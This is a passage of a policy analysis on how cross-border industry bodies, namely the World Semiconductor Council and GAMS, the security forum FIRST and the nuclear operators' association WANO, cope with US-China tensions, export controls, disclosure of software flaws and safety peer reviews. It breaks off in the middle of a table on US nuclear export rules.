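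China and Taiwan can both attend because nobody has to say whether Taiwan is a country. Taiwan's association is a member under the name "Chinese Taipei", which Taiwan also uses at the Olympics. The word "authorities" in GAMS's title similarly covers Taiwan's officials without calling them a government. It also suits the European Commission, which isn't a national government.

This arrangement has also given officials from Beijing and Taipei a place to meet. Beijing suspended its official channel with Taipei in 2016, but officials from the two sides held a bilateral meeting alongside GAMS the following year. They discussed subjects such as subsidies, tariffs and encryption, according to 經濟部國際貿易局's *參加第 18 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2017), a report by Taiwan's trade bureau. They met alongside GAMS again in 2018 and 2019.

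### A listed company in the chair

Nanxiang Chen of Yangtze Memory, a Chinese maker of the flash memory chips that store data in phones and computers, chaired the council's meeting in Qingdao on 22 May 2025. The US government had put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List in December 2022, but the American delegation still attended. David Goeckeler of SanDisk, which competes directly with Yangtze Memory, led the delegation (World Semiconductor Council, 2025).

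Chen could take the chair because American companies may still meet executives of a company on the US Entity List. The council discusses tariffs and customs codes, so an American delegate has little reason to reveal controlled technology. Yangtze Memory also has no council membership to suspend, because the Chinese association is the member.

Huawei's listing in May 2019 hadn't disrupted the council's meeting either. The council met as planned in Xiamen, China, six days after Huawei suspended its JEDEC membership.

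The council held its thirtieth meeting in Geneva on 11 June 2026. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, led the American delegation, Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese delegation, and Cliff Hou of TSMC led the delegation from Taiwan (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). The WTO's director-general and ambassadors from the six members' home governments also attended. The host chair, Erik Rein of Bosch, told delegates that the industry supported a world where "competition doesn't equate to confrontation" (I-Connect007, 2026). China's association will host the next meeting in Shanghai in May 2027.

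### Where members want the same thing

Tariffs are the easiest subject for the council because chip makers in all six places sell abroad. In 2006 the GAMS governments agreed to abolish duties on packages that contain several chips. The council then campaigned to expand the Information Technology Agreement, and WTO members agreed to the expansion in 2015. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016) lists the removal of tariffs among the council's main accomplishments. Many other countries and industries also wanted the expansion, so it is hard to say how much the council contributed.

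Encryption is a clearer example. Most electronic products use it, and a country can keep foreign chips out by requiring its own encryption methods. In 2013 the council adopted principles that favour international standards and equal treatment of foreign products. Foreign companies also wanted to join the cryptography group of TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards, and by May 2025 some had. The council described this as a result of the governments' regular exchanges on encryption rules. If it was, the exchanges helped foreign companies enter a body that China controls.

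But even on tariffs, the council can't hold a member to its commitments. In 2017 China raised its duty on a class of chips, multi-component integrated circuits, when it converted its tariff schedule to new customs codes. Under American and European pressure, Chinese officials promised to hand over a spreadsheet of their calculations that same day. A year later other governments were still asking for a written explanation and wanted to set a deadline, but China insisted on removing the date from the chair's summary, according to 經濟部國際貿易局's *參加第 19 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2018).

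### The emissions goal

Chip factories use perfluorinated compounds (PFCs) to etch circuits and clean equipment. Kilogram for kilogram, these gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide, and some stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. A factory can reduce its emissions by using less of these gases, switching to less harmful ones, or destroying the leftover gas before it reaches the chimney.

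The council's members have committed to raising their emissions "reduction rate" from 82.6% in 2022 to 85% by 2030, a much more modest goal than cutting emissions by 85% from today's level. The joint statements don't define the term, but it presumably means the share of potential emissions that factories prevent. In that case, out of every 100 tonnes that would escape without controls, 17.4 tonnes escaped in 2022 and 15 would escape in 2030.

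That would cut emissions per unit of production by about 14%. If potential emissions grew by more than 16% over the same period, the industry could meet its goal and still emit more than it did in 2022. This is quite likely, because AI has greatly increased demand for chips. Worldwide chip sales rose 26% in 2025 alone, although sales are an imperfect guide to production because prices change too.

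Outsiders cannot easily tell how much progress members have made. In 2025 the council said it "will periodically publish" industry-wide results, but in 2026 it said only that it aimed to share them. Neither joint statement gives a reduction rate for any year after 2022. Governments asked the council in 2015 to publish independently verified data on its website (Government/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, *Chairman's Summary*, 2015) and repeated the request in 2018. The council also planned a late-2026 review of a possible broader goal that would include emissions from the electricity factories buy.

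The work on water and safety is at an earlier stage. Members have agreed on a formula for the share of water that a factory recycles, tested it on data from 2024 and begun to collect figures for 2025. Five of the six associations take part in the water scheme, and five supply safety data. The council hasn't said which association is missing in either case, or why. It may not be the same one in both, and assuming that it is China's would be a guess.

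The safety data are totals for whole associations, so they can show whether the industry's record is improving but not what went wrong in a competitor's factory. They reveal much less than the incident reports that AI developers hope to exchange.

### How the exchange on subsidies got stuck

Governments have spent heavily on chip factories, including $52 billion under the US CHIPS Act of 2022. WTO members are supposed to notify one another of their subsidies, but many do so late, incompletely or not at all. In 2017 the council and the GAMS governments tried to address this with guidelines for what they call "regional support". Under these guidelines, support should be transparent, treat foreign companies fairly and not distort trade.

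The guidelines are voluntary, but they require a government to consult if another asks about one of its programmes. Taiwan's trade bureau reported that China insisted on limiting two provisions, on government shareholdings and on the risk of creating excess capacity, to what the WTO's subsidy agreement already covered. Wolff still considers the guidelines an advance on WTO rules, partly because they also cover services.

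Each government then began to describe some of its programmes, starting with five, assess them against the guidelines and answer questions from the others. At the 2018 workshop China gave only a general account of its policies. When the others pressed for details, its officials said they weren't authorised to release some of the information and that Chinese trade secrets law protected the rest. A draft of the chair's summary that year mentioned gaps in what members had submitted, but China had the wording replaced.

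The exchange broke down in October 2019. According to 經濟部國際貿易局's *參加第 20 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2019), the other five governments presented reviews of their programmes, but the Chinese delegation had an executive from a national chip investment fund explain how the fund worked. The executive declined to answer questions about Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, citing unfamiliarity with it. A Chinese official added that the plan didn't focus on chips and pointed out that the guidelines were voluntary.

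Two days later, Chinese officials refused to continue the exchange or to add two more programmes for each member. They argued that GAMS should discuss the industry's current problems, such as a 10% fall in worldwide revenue, and suggested meeting every two or three years instead of every year. After hours of argument, the chair closed the meeting without a summary, reportedly for the first time. The failure also hurt Taiwanese chip makers, who wanted the draft's request for more time to replace a restricted chemical.

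China didn't carry out its threat to meet less often. Its officials attended the 2024 meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission chairs global semiconductor meeting* (2024), and by then the members had reviewed 42 programmes. The council hasn't published a breakdown by member, but seven programmes from each of the six members would total 42, so China probably accepted the two extra programmes it had rejected in 2019.

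In 2023 members started on another 12 programmes. Officials discussed them at workshops in Berlin in 2024 and Busan in 2025. The council had hoped they would finish in Busan, but they didn't, and by June 2026 the governments had shown no sign of planning another workshop that year. The council says the governments disagree about what counts as a support programme. It asked them to decide whether to finish the 12, begin a new round or replace the exchange with something informal.

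The associations themselves seemed to be making more progress in 2025. At the Qingdao meeting, all six agreed on two draft principles. The first was that governments should report every transfer of funds specific to the chip industry, even if the money passes through a private body. The second was that a company receiving government money should also put substantial funds of its own at risk. The agreement was notable because Chen was the chair, and state investment funds had helped to found Yangtze Memory. But the associations still needed the governments' support, and the 2026 joint statement doesn't mention the draft principles.

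### Why the statements don't mention export controls

Export controls are probably the most important trade dispute in the chip industry, yet neither the 2025 nor the 2026 joint statement of the World Semiconductor Council mentions them. The council comes closest when it asks for a "more predictable trade environment" and notes that government policies have sometimes made supply chains more vulnerable. Japan's industry association, JEITA, is slightly more open. Its *第 30回世界半導体会議（WSC）の開催結果について* (2026) lists restrictive rules on imports and exports among the developments the council is watching.

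The subject hasn't always been so delicate. The 2012 GAMS agenda included restrictions in import and export rules, according to 經濟部國際貿易局's *參加第 13 屆政府間半導體會議（GAMS）出國報告* (2012), though that item may not have concerned controls like today's.

Members still want to meet. In December 2024, after a new round of US export controls, the Chinese association publicly advised Chinese companies to be cautious about buying American chips, but five months later it welcomed American executives to Qingdao. American companies also complain about the controls because they lose sales in China.

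But all six associations would find it difficult to agree on what to say about export controls. If the American association signed a protest with China's, it would be siding with a rival against its own government. A text that criticised export controls in general would embarrass the Chinese association too, because China restricts exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers need. Delegates may well have raised the subject in private in Geneva, where officials and executives held a panel on chip policy and a lunch.

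### Does the council survive because it decides so little?

The council's defenders value the contact itself. Wolff argues that there is "no substitute for direct engagement" and that members found common ground on subsidies by listening carefully. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2016 that better communication with governments was perhaps the council's biggest accomplishment. Both helped to build the council, so their favorable view of it is to be expected.

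A sceptic could reply that even a unanimous council often fails to get what it asks for. In 2025 all six associations urged governments to extend a WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which include the design files and software that chip makers send across borders every day, but WTO members let the ban expire in 2026.

The sceptic is probably right that the council has survived because companies can leave the hardest questions about subsidies to their governments, as they did again in 2026. The companies met in China in May of both 2015 and 2019. China isn't listed among the delegations at the governments' meeting (GAMS) in autumn 2015, and it blocked the chair's summary at the autumn 2019 meeting, but the companies kept meeting. If the council had needed China to agree to binding rules on subsidies, it might well have lost its Chinese member in 2019.

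The council can still be useful. Most of what its members have achieved, such as the common water formula and the talks between Chinese and Taiwanese officials, required only that both sides keep attending. The drawback is that members tend to put aside the disputes that matter most to them. If governments make the subsidy exchange informal, the council will lose much of its most contentious business, and the Shanghai meeting should be easier to hold.

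## What happens when members must share software flaws?

Unlike chip executives, who can meet every year without sharing secrets, security teams have to share sensitive details. A warning about a software flaw must explain what is wrong, and the explanation also helps attackers. The American and Chinese governments have both made such sharing harder. US export rules led FIRST, the forum of incident response teams, to suspend Huawei in 2019, and Huawei doesn't seem to have returned. Since 2021 Chinese law has required manufacturers to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and in 2025 Microsoft cut back what it tells Chinese security companies in advance.

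### The days before a fix

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a router that hospitals use. She tells the manufacturer privately and gives it time to write and test a fix, called a patch. Once the patch is ready, she and the manufacturer disclose the flaw publicly, and the hospitals install the patch. Security engineers call this coordinated disclosure. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives manufacturers 90 days to release a patch.

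*Dragon Tails*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022), points out that the process is often messier than this. Many products share components, so one flaw can affect hundreds of manufacturers, and each needs time to prepare its own patch. Somebody has to decide which of them to tell early, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the patch comes out, so called because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it. Intelligence services want zero-days, but the flaws don't stay useful for long. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), also published by the Atlantic Council, compares them to raspberries, which spoil quickly. An intelligence service therefore needs a steady supply, and it would have one if it saw manufacturers' reports of flaws as they came in.

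But excluding Chinese researchers would do harm too. Scott and colleagues say these researchers have dominated the main hacking contests, and the programs in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, for at least a decade. If they stop reporting flaws, those flaws will remain for someone else to find.

### Why FIRST suspended Huawei

Huawei says its product security team joined FIRST in 2010. By 2019 the forum had 492 teams in 92 countries. Fierce Network's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* reports that the suspension shut Huawei out of the groups where members discuss threats in detail, and out of an automated platform for sharing information about malicious software.

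FIRST suspended Huawei on legal advice and didn't accuse it of misusing anything. It said it regretted having to suspend the company to comply with changes in US export rules. According to Segal (2019) in *Cyber Week in Review*, the difficulty was that nobody knew for certain whether the information members shared counted as restricted technology.

The temporary licence of May 2019 expressly allowed people to tell Huawei about security flaws, but only flaws in items "owned, possessed, or controlled" by Huawei (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). FIRST's members exchange much more than that. For example, a report about malicious software found at a Brazilian bank may have nothing to do with any Huawei product.

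From 19 August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security also required anyone using the licence to get a written statement from the Huawei company concerned before sending it anything. The statement had to identify what Huawei would receive and confirm that the licence covered the intended use. A phone company sending Huawei a patch could manage this, but it would hardly work for a platform that automatically distributes data to hundreds of teams. FIRST didn't name this change as its reason, but a directory kept by TF-CSIRT, a European network of response teams, dates the end of Huawei's membership to 2 September, two weeks after the change.

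FIRST wanted the US government to let people who respond to cyberattacks work together even when sanctions apply. According to Udemans, it warned that the internet's stability is at risk "when regulation directly affects the ability to cooperate". It also promised to work with both Huawei and the bureau.

It got part of what it wanted a year later, in August 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the temporary licence but made the clause on security research and flaws permanent (*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). Companies and trade associations had argued that unpatched Huawei phones would endanger everyone on the same network. Some pointed out that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers still used Huawei equipment. The bureau agreed that the Entity List shouldn't hinder the disclosure of flaws, and it dropped the requirement for a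 written statement along with the licence.

A Google engineer who finds a flaw in a Huawei phone can therefore tell Huawei without a licence. But the permanent clause uses the same criteria as the temporary one, so it doesn't clearly cover the general exchange of threat information that FIRST exists for. The later exemption for standards work doesn't clearly cover it either.

Huawei's suspension was meant to be temporary, but TF-CSIRT's entry for the company, last changed in November 2025, still shows it as a non-member of FIRST. Ransomware.live's March 2026 list, *CSIRTs / CERTs in China*, names seven other Chinese teams as FIRST members: those of Alibaba, Tencent Cloud, ZTE, China Mobile, Hikvision and Dahua, and CNCERT/CC, China's national response team. Hikvision and Dahua are on the Entity List, which evidently doesn't rule out membership. It isn't clear whether FIRST refused to take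 Huawei back or Huawei stopped asking.

Elsewhere, Huawei joined the network of response teams run by the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sponsored by the United Arab Emirates' national team, according to Security MEA's *Huawei becomes the first global ICT play to officially join the OIC-CERT*. In Europe, TF-CSIRT refused to accredit Huawei's team in 2020 and again in 2024, though it still lists the team's contact details. FIRST meanwhile kept growing and had 830 teams in 113 countries by December 2025, according to Knowles's *Zyxel joins FIRST, boosting global product security role* (2025).

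### China's rules of 2021

In July 2021 three Chinese government bodies issued rules on flaws in "network products", which include both hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, written for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, set out different duties for different groups:

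| Who | Must they tell the ministry? | Other main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that provide a product | Yes, within two days | Fix the flaw, and warn users and the makers of any faulty component |
| Companies that operate a network | No | Check for flaws and repair them promptly |
| People and companies that look for flaws in others' products | No, but the rules encourage it | Don't publish before the maker has dealt with the flaw, and don't tell foreigners other than the maker |

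The reports go to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Most flaws take far longer than two days to fix, so the ministry will usually learn of them while customers are still exposed.

English-language accounts often describe the reporting duty as broader. Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) reported that researchers must notify the government, and *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US congressional commission on China (USCC), says something similar. Cary and Del Rosso believe companies must also report flaws in products they merely use. The law firm's summary doesn't support these readings, but the treatment of Alibaba a few months later suggests officials expect more than the text requires.

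Cary and Del Rosso also describe the duty as applying to any company doing business in China. If so, an American manufacturer that sells there could have to report software flaws in its own products to the Chinese ministry, even if its security forum kept Chinese companies out.

The limit on telling foreigners affects industry bodies more directly. A Chinese research team that finds a flaw in a Cisco router may tell Cisco, because Cisco makes the router, but the team may not warn AT&T or the foreign members of FIRST until the flaw is public. Chinese researchers therefore cannot legally give foreign colleagues the early warnings that forums like FIRST were set up to provide, though those colleagues remain free to warn them.

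Most security engineers would agree with some of the rules, such as those that bar researchers from publishing a flaw before there is a fix, exaggerating its dangers or handing out tools for exploiting it. Other rules serve the state more plainly. For example, one bans publishing flaws during major national events without the approval of the Ministry of Public Security.

The fines are small, with a maximum of 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000) for a manufacturer that refuses to correct a breach or causes serious harm by it. Amendments in the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), adopted in October 2025 and in effect since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches of network security to 10 million yuan. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still list the 2021 rules as part of current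 Chinese law. Separate measures that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours, so Chinese companies must now report attacks as well as flaws.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

Log4j is free software that records what a program does. Programmers around the world have built it into their products, and volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain it. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, the cloud computing arm of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, found a severe flaw in Log4j. By some estimates, a tenth of the world's digital systems were vulnerable.

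- **24 November 2021:** The engineer, Chen Zhaojun, reported the flaw to Apache in a private email.
- **26 November:** The two-day limit for telling the ministry ran out, if it applied to Alibaba Cloud.
- **9 December:** By this date Chen had warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on security forums. Details became public. MIIT later said that another security organisation had reported the flaw to it that day.
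- **10 December:** Apache announced a corrected version.
- **22 December:** Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats.

Accounts agree that the ministry acted because Alibaba Cloud hadn't promptly told it about the flaw, but differ on which obligation the company had broken. Alibaba Cloud accepted that it had been slow and promised to comply better. Some press reports cited the 2021 rules. The Wall Street Journal pointed instead to a clause in Alibaba Cloud's contract with the ministry's sharing platform. A source told Scott and colleagues that this was more likely, although they thought the rules could apply equally well.

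The contract seems the better explanation. Apache provides Log4j, and Alibaba Cloud only found the flaw, so under the law firm's reading the rules merely encouraged it to tell the ministry. Alibaba Cloud might still have had to report the flaw in its own products if they contained Log4j. But Duan and Xie list only warnings and fines as penalties for manufacturers, whereas losing a place in a partnership is the kind of penalty one would expect for breaking the partnership's terms.

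Chen had followed international practice for reporting flaws, and Chinese law allowed his report because Apache was the maker, but his employer was still punished. Other Chinese companies may not have cared much about the legal basis for the punishment. An American government review board warned that the case could have "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure". A Chinese company can avoid the same trouble by telling the ministry and the maker at the same time, but the government would then learn of the flaw before a patch exists.

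### Did Chinese researchers stop reporting?

Scott and colleagues tested for a chilling effect by checking whether Chinese reports of flaws fell around the dates of the new rules. Companies such as Microsoft and Red Hat usually credit whoever reported a flaw when they fix it, so the researchers tracked these credits over time. They found some effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected.

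The study had little data from after the rules took effect, because it appeared only a year later, in September 2022. It also counted only flaws that companies had fixed and credited to whoever reported them. A researcher who tells both Microsoft and the ministry looks the same in these figures as one who tells only Microsoft, so the figures can't show how early the government learned of a flaw.

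American policy may have done more to reduce reporting. Cary and Del Rosso note that, in the same study, some Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List. American software users had been benefiting from those companies' research.

### Where the reports go

Critics of the rules suspect that the ministry passes flaws to China's hackers. Cary and Del Rosso investigated this by comparing the text of the rules with the membership lists and annual reports of China's flaw databases. They found a route by which reports could reach intelligence agencies:

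1. A manufacturer reports a flaw to MIIT's platform.
2. The rules require the ministry to share it with the Ministry of Public Security and CNCERT/CC, which runs a national flaw database.
3. That database gives information to technical partners, who are supposed to use it to protect customers.
4. The partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They also include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that investigators have connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem.

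This evidence shows who can get access to the reports, but not what they do with them. The study doesn't trace any flaw from a manufacturer's report to an attack. It is also not known how quickly the ministry passes reports on, which matters a great deal if most flaws lose their value within weeks.

Independently of the 2021 rules, the Ministry of State Security also runs its own database and requires the companies that support it to contribute flaws. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 such companies, with at least 1,190 researchers, who provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them in the most serious category. They conclude that the ministry "almost certainly" assesses these flaws for use in attacks, which is an inference, but a reasonable one about an intelligence agency. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the same database delayed publishing serious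 flaws that Chinese hackers were using.

Microsoft reported in its *Digital Defense Report 2022* that hacking groups based in China were using more zero-days, and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Microsoft can see many attacks because its software is so common, but it had less than a year of data since the rules took effect. Cary and Del Rosso, who are not inclined to defend the rules, caution that this isn't enough to establish a trend. The groups might also have bought more flaws, found more themselves or become easier to detect.

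Some of the evidence suggests ordinary bureaucratic trouble as well as a plan. CNCERT/CC's database published fewer flaws after the rules took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think this was probably because the rules now require waiting for a patch before publication, rather than because China was hoarding flaws.

CNCERT/CC responded to a request for comment on the study by pointing to its website for press releases. Chinese officials generally deny that their government hacks foreign companies and accuse the United States of doing the same. In January 2025 the Global Times reported on an investigation in which CNCERT/CC blamed American attackers for stealing trade secrets from a large Chinese technology company through flaws in Microsoft's email software. Whether or not that accusation is true, it doesn't show who reads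 the reports that manufacturers have to file.

### What the US government does with flaws

The United States also keeps some software flaws secret. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, treats these flaws as a strategic resource in US competition with China and asks whether the US government could acquire enough of them to support more hacking operations abroad.

When a US agency discovers or buys a flaw that the manufacturer doesn't know about, the agency is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials from the intelligence agencies and from civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury then decide whether to tell the manufacturer, weighing the flaw's value for spying against the danger to the public if someone else finds it. Under the current rules, which the White House published in 2017, disclosure is supposed to be the usual outcome,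 but the government can exempt flaws that it obtained under a confidentiality agreement.

The public can't easily check how well this works. The US government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but not how many it kept secret. In the best-known failure, the National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years and reportedly told Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tool. In 2017 someone published the tool, and a month later attackers used it in WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across Britain and which the US government blamed on North Korea.

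The American and Chinese governments differ most in how they learn about flaws from companies. American manufacturers generally have no duty to report newly found flaws to the government, so it has to find them itself, buy them or rely on voluntary disclosure. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. China's rules cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which an intelligence agency would most want.

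Although the US doesn't require companies to report software flaws to the government, Chinese companies still have some reason for concern. In 2013 Microsoft confirmed that it gave several US agencies early information about flaws in its products, and said this helped the agencies protect themselves.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 Microsoft has run the Microsoft Active Protections Program for companies that make security software. Members receive details of flaws shortly before Microsoft publishes its patches, so that they can update their own products. The details sometimes included code demonstrating the flaw, which helps a security company test its defences but would also help an attacker. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program in 2025.

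Microsoft had already expelled one Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. But it kept admitting other Chinese companies, presumably because they protected millions of Windows users in China.

In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The first known attacks came on about 7 July, after Microsoft had briefed members of the scheme and a day before it released its first patches. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China, two of them linked to the state, and investigated whether a member had leaked the details. The timing is suspicious, but a leak isn't the only explanation. A researcher had demonstrated the original flaws at a contest in Berlin that May, so others knew where to look.

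Microsoft said in August that it had limited what it sends to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments. It did this without waiting to prove a leak. Instead of demonstration code, those members now get a more general written description, and they get it when the patch comes out rather than beforehand.

This approach has an advantage over expulsion, because Microsoft doesn't have to decide which Chinese companies are trustworthy. It also keeps the companies in the scheme, where Microsoft can restore their access if Chinese law changes. But people in China who use those companies' security products now have to wait for protection until after the patch is public, when attackers can study it too.

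## How do nuclear operators inspect one another across political lines?

Nuclear operators let employees of foreign companies walk through their plants, watch staff at work and record any problems. They do this through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose Chinese, American, European and Russian members have all stayed in it through US sanctions and the war in Ukraine. Members reveal more to one another than chip executives do, yet politics has damaged WANO less than it damaged FIRST. One reason is that an accident anywhere hurts every operator. Another is that US law makes unusual allowances for advice on reactor safety, but the US government is much stricter with one Chinese member, China General Nuclear (CGN).

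### Why operators help one another

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test. Its operators didn't know how unstable the reactor was at low power, although an accident near Leningrad in 1975 had given Soviet officials a warning about the same design. The explosion also harmed companies that had nothing to do with Chernobyl. Italy closed its reactors after Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and its Senate didn't approve a return to nuclear power until September 2026.

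The Chernobyl accident "made it clear that an event at one plant impacted every plant", according to World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026). Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989 for that reason. American companies had already set up a similar domestic body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. WANO's stated mission is to improve safety "independent of geopolitical and national boundaries", and it had 460 nuclear units as members when its chairman changed in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*.

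A well-run company therefore has a selfish motive to help a badly run one, and both have a motive to hide near misses from the public.

### What happens in a peer review

A review team usually has 15 to 25 people and stays for two or three weeks. Most do similar jobs at other members' plants, for example as shift supervisors, maintenance managers or radiation specialists. They compare what they see with WANO's written objectives, which go beyond what the law typically requires.

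Suppose a reviewer watches a technician isolate a pump. The plant's procedure requires a colleague to confirm that it is the right pump, but the technician skips this step. One lapse means little, but if other reviewers notice the same shortcut in the control room and in training, the team may conclude that managers tolerate it and may report this as an area for improvement.

WANO also gives the operator's senior managers an overall assessment in private. The operator can show the report to its regulator, but WANO doesn't publish it.

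If the operator hasn't dealt with the problems by the follow-up two years later, WANO can raise them with the company's chief executive, who may not want to look careless in front of other chief executives. But WANO can't fine a company or close a plant, and unlike INPO, it doesn't have the backing of a regulator and an insurer.

A full review every few years can miss a plant that gets worse in between. Tom Mitchell, who chaired WANO until 2025, told World Nuclear News that the association was moving to more regular contact with members. Some of this contact is routine, such as when a plant that needs to replace its steam generators asks its regional centre to find another operator that has already done it and knows what went wrong.

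### Reviewing Tianwan 6 by remote link

WANO also reviews new reactors before they reach criticality, when the nuclear chain reaction first sustains itself. Faults are easier to correct before that point because the reactor hasn't yet made its equipment radioactive. Reviewers look at areas including operators' performance, maintenance, work planning and emergency preparations.

In January 2021 the sixth reactor at Tianwan, in Jiangsu province, was due for a pre-startup peer review, but pandemic travel restrictions kept foreign experts away. According to World Nuclear News' *Pre-startup peer review conducted remotely at Chinese reactor*, Chinese specialists inspected the plant from 9 to 20 January while WANO's international experts guided them by remote link. The operator had agreed on this arrangement with WANO's Moscow Centre and a Chinese industry association.

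The specialists on site came from companies including China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), CGN and State Power Investment Corporation. CNNC owned half of the company that runs Tianwan, and China Power Investment Corporation, which had merged into State Power Investment Corporation in 2015, owned another 30%. So some of the inspectors worked for the plant's owners, and the experts abroad depended on them for much of what they knew about the plant.

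A deputy director of the Moscow Centre praised the evaluators' skill, and the praise may well have been deserved, but their independence was the greater concern. The arrangement was closer to a supervised self-assessment than to a normal peer review. It was also a response to an emergency, so it isn't good evidence of how WANO usually reviews Chinese reactors.

### How much influence do Chinese members have?

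WANO has four Chinese members: CNNC, CGN, State Power Investment Corporation and China Huaneng Group. In February 2019 the association's members voted at a meeting in South Africa to open an office in Shanghai. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* sets out a plan in three stages:

1. A branch office with about 40 staff, under the control of WANO's London office.
2. A support centre, still managed from London but able to help other regions.
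3. A full regional centre like those in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, if the members approve it in another vote.

The office now has 68 staff and is in the second stage, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*. Mitchell said in 2025 that work on a full centre was progressing, but no vote had been reported by early December 2026. World Nuclear News's account of WANO's general meeting in Tokyo that September, which drew more than 400 people from 38 countries, doesn't mention one. CNNC will host the next general meeting in Shanghai in 2028.

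A full centre would give China more say in how WANO is run. Each regional centre has three seats on the Governing Board, which sets policy. One goes to the region's chair, one to the chief executive of its largest member and one to a person the region nominates. If WANO applied the same rule to Shanghai, Chinese companies would probably fill most of the three new seats.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) lists two governors from Chinese companies. Zhang Yi, who chairs the operator of the Tianwan plant, is a governor for the Moscow Centre, and Zou Zhengyu of China National Nuclear Power, a CNNC subsidiary, is a governor for the Tokyo Centre. A Chinese company can belong to the Moscow Centre because WANO's regions don't strictly follow geography. Tianwan's first four reactors came from Russia, so its operator has technical reasons to keep in close contact with Russian plants.

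The other governors include INPO head Robert Willard, Cédric Lewandowski of the French utility EDF, and Alexander Shutikov, head of Rosenergoatom, which operates Russia's nuclear plants. Russia has therefore kept both a regional centre and a seat on the board, even though its army seized Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, in March 2022. Mitchell said the industry had "remained united" during those years, though Ukraine's operator might disagree.

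The regional structure probably made this easier. A member deals mainly with its own regional centre, so an American company can belong to the same association as Russia's Rosenergoatom without often working with it. Expelling Rosenergoatom would also have ended WANO's reviews of its reactors, and an accident at one of them could still have affected everyone else.

### What near-perfect scores leave out

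WANO turns its members' performance data into 14 indicators and a composite index with a maximum of 100, according to China Daily's *19 CNNC nuclear power units anticipated to achieve full marks on WANO*. The indicators cover nuclear safety, power generation, equipment reliability and industrial safety.

CNNC expected 19 of its 22 eligible units to score 100 in December 2021 and all 22 to average 99.51, which implies an average of about 96.4 for the other three. These excellent scores suggest that the plants run reliably.

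But so many units score exactly 100 that the index can't distinguish a good plant from an outstanding one. A unit evidently gets full marks by reaching a set level on each indicator, and doing better earns nothing more. The index is still useful for spotting a plant whose performance has begun to decline.

The index also measures routine performance, while the worst accidents usually involve something that isn't routine. A plant can run for years without an unplanned shutdown and still have a sea wall that is too low, as Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant did before the 2011 tsunami. The index wouldn't show whether a junior operator feels able to contradict a manager either, though peer reviewers have some chance of noticing that.

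CNNC calculated the scores itself and was free to announce them. An operator can publish a favorable score while the report on its weaknesses stays confidential, so the public is likely to see better news from WANO's work than its members do.

### Why CGN could stay after the US listed it

The US Commerce Department put CGN on the Entity List in August 2019, accusing it of trying to obtain American nuclear technology for military use. Export controls led several standards bodies to restrict Huawei that year, but CGN remained active in WANO. *Safety Organisation Completes Registration Of China Branch Office* (Dalton, 2020) reported in April 2020 that a CGN manager would be one of three deputy directors at WANO's Shanghai office. CGN's specialists also took part in the Tianwan review.

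WANO hasn't explained this publicly, but US export law is a likely reason. Most reactor technology falls under the Department of Energy's Part 810 regulation rather than the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR). At first sight, Part 810 looks worse for a body like WANO, because it covers technology for operating, maintaining and repairing the main parts of a reactor, and counts training and working knowledge as assistance. American engineers who advise a Chinese plant on its cooling system may therefore need permission, even if they hand over no documents.

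The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), the current version of the regulation, provides two routes that are faster than ordinary applications when safety is at stake. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) gives the time ordinary applications take.

| Route | What it covers | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
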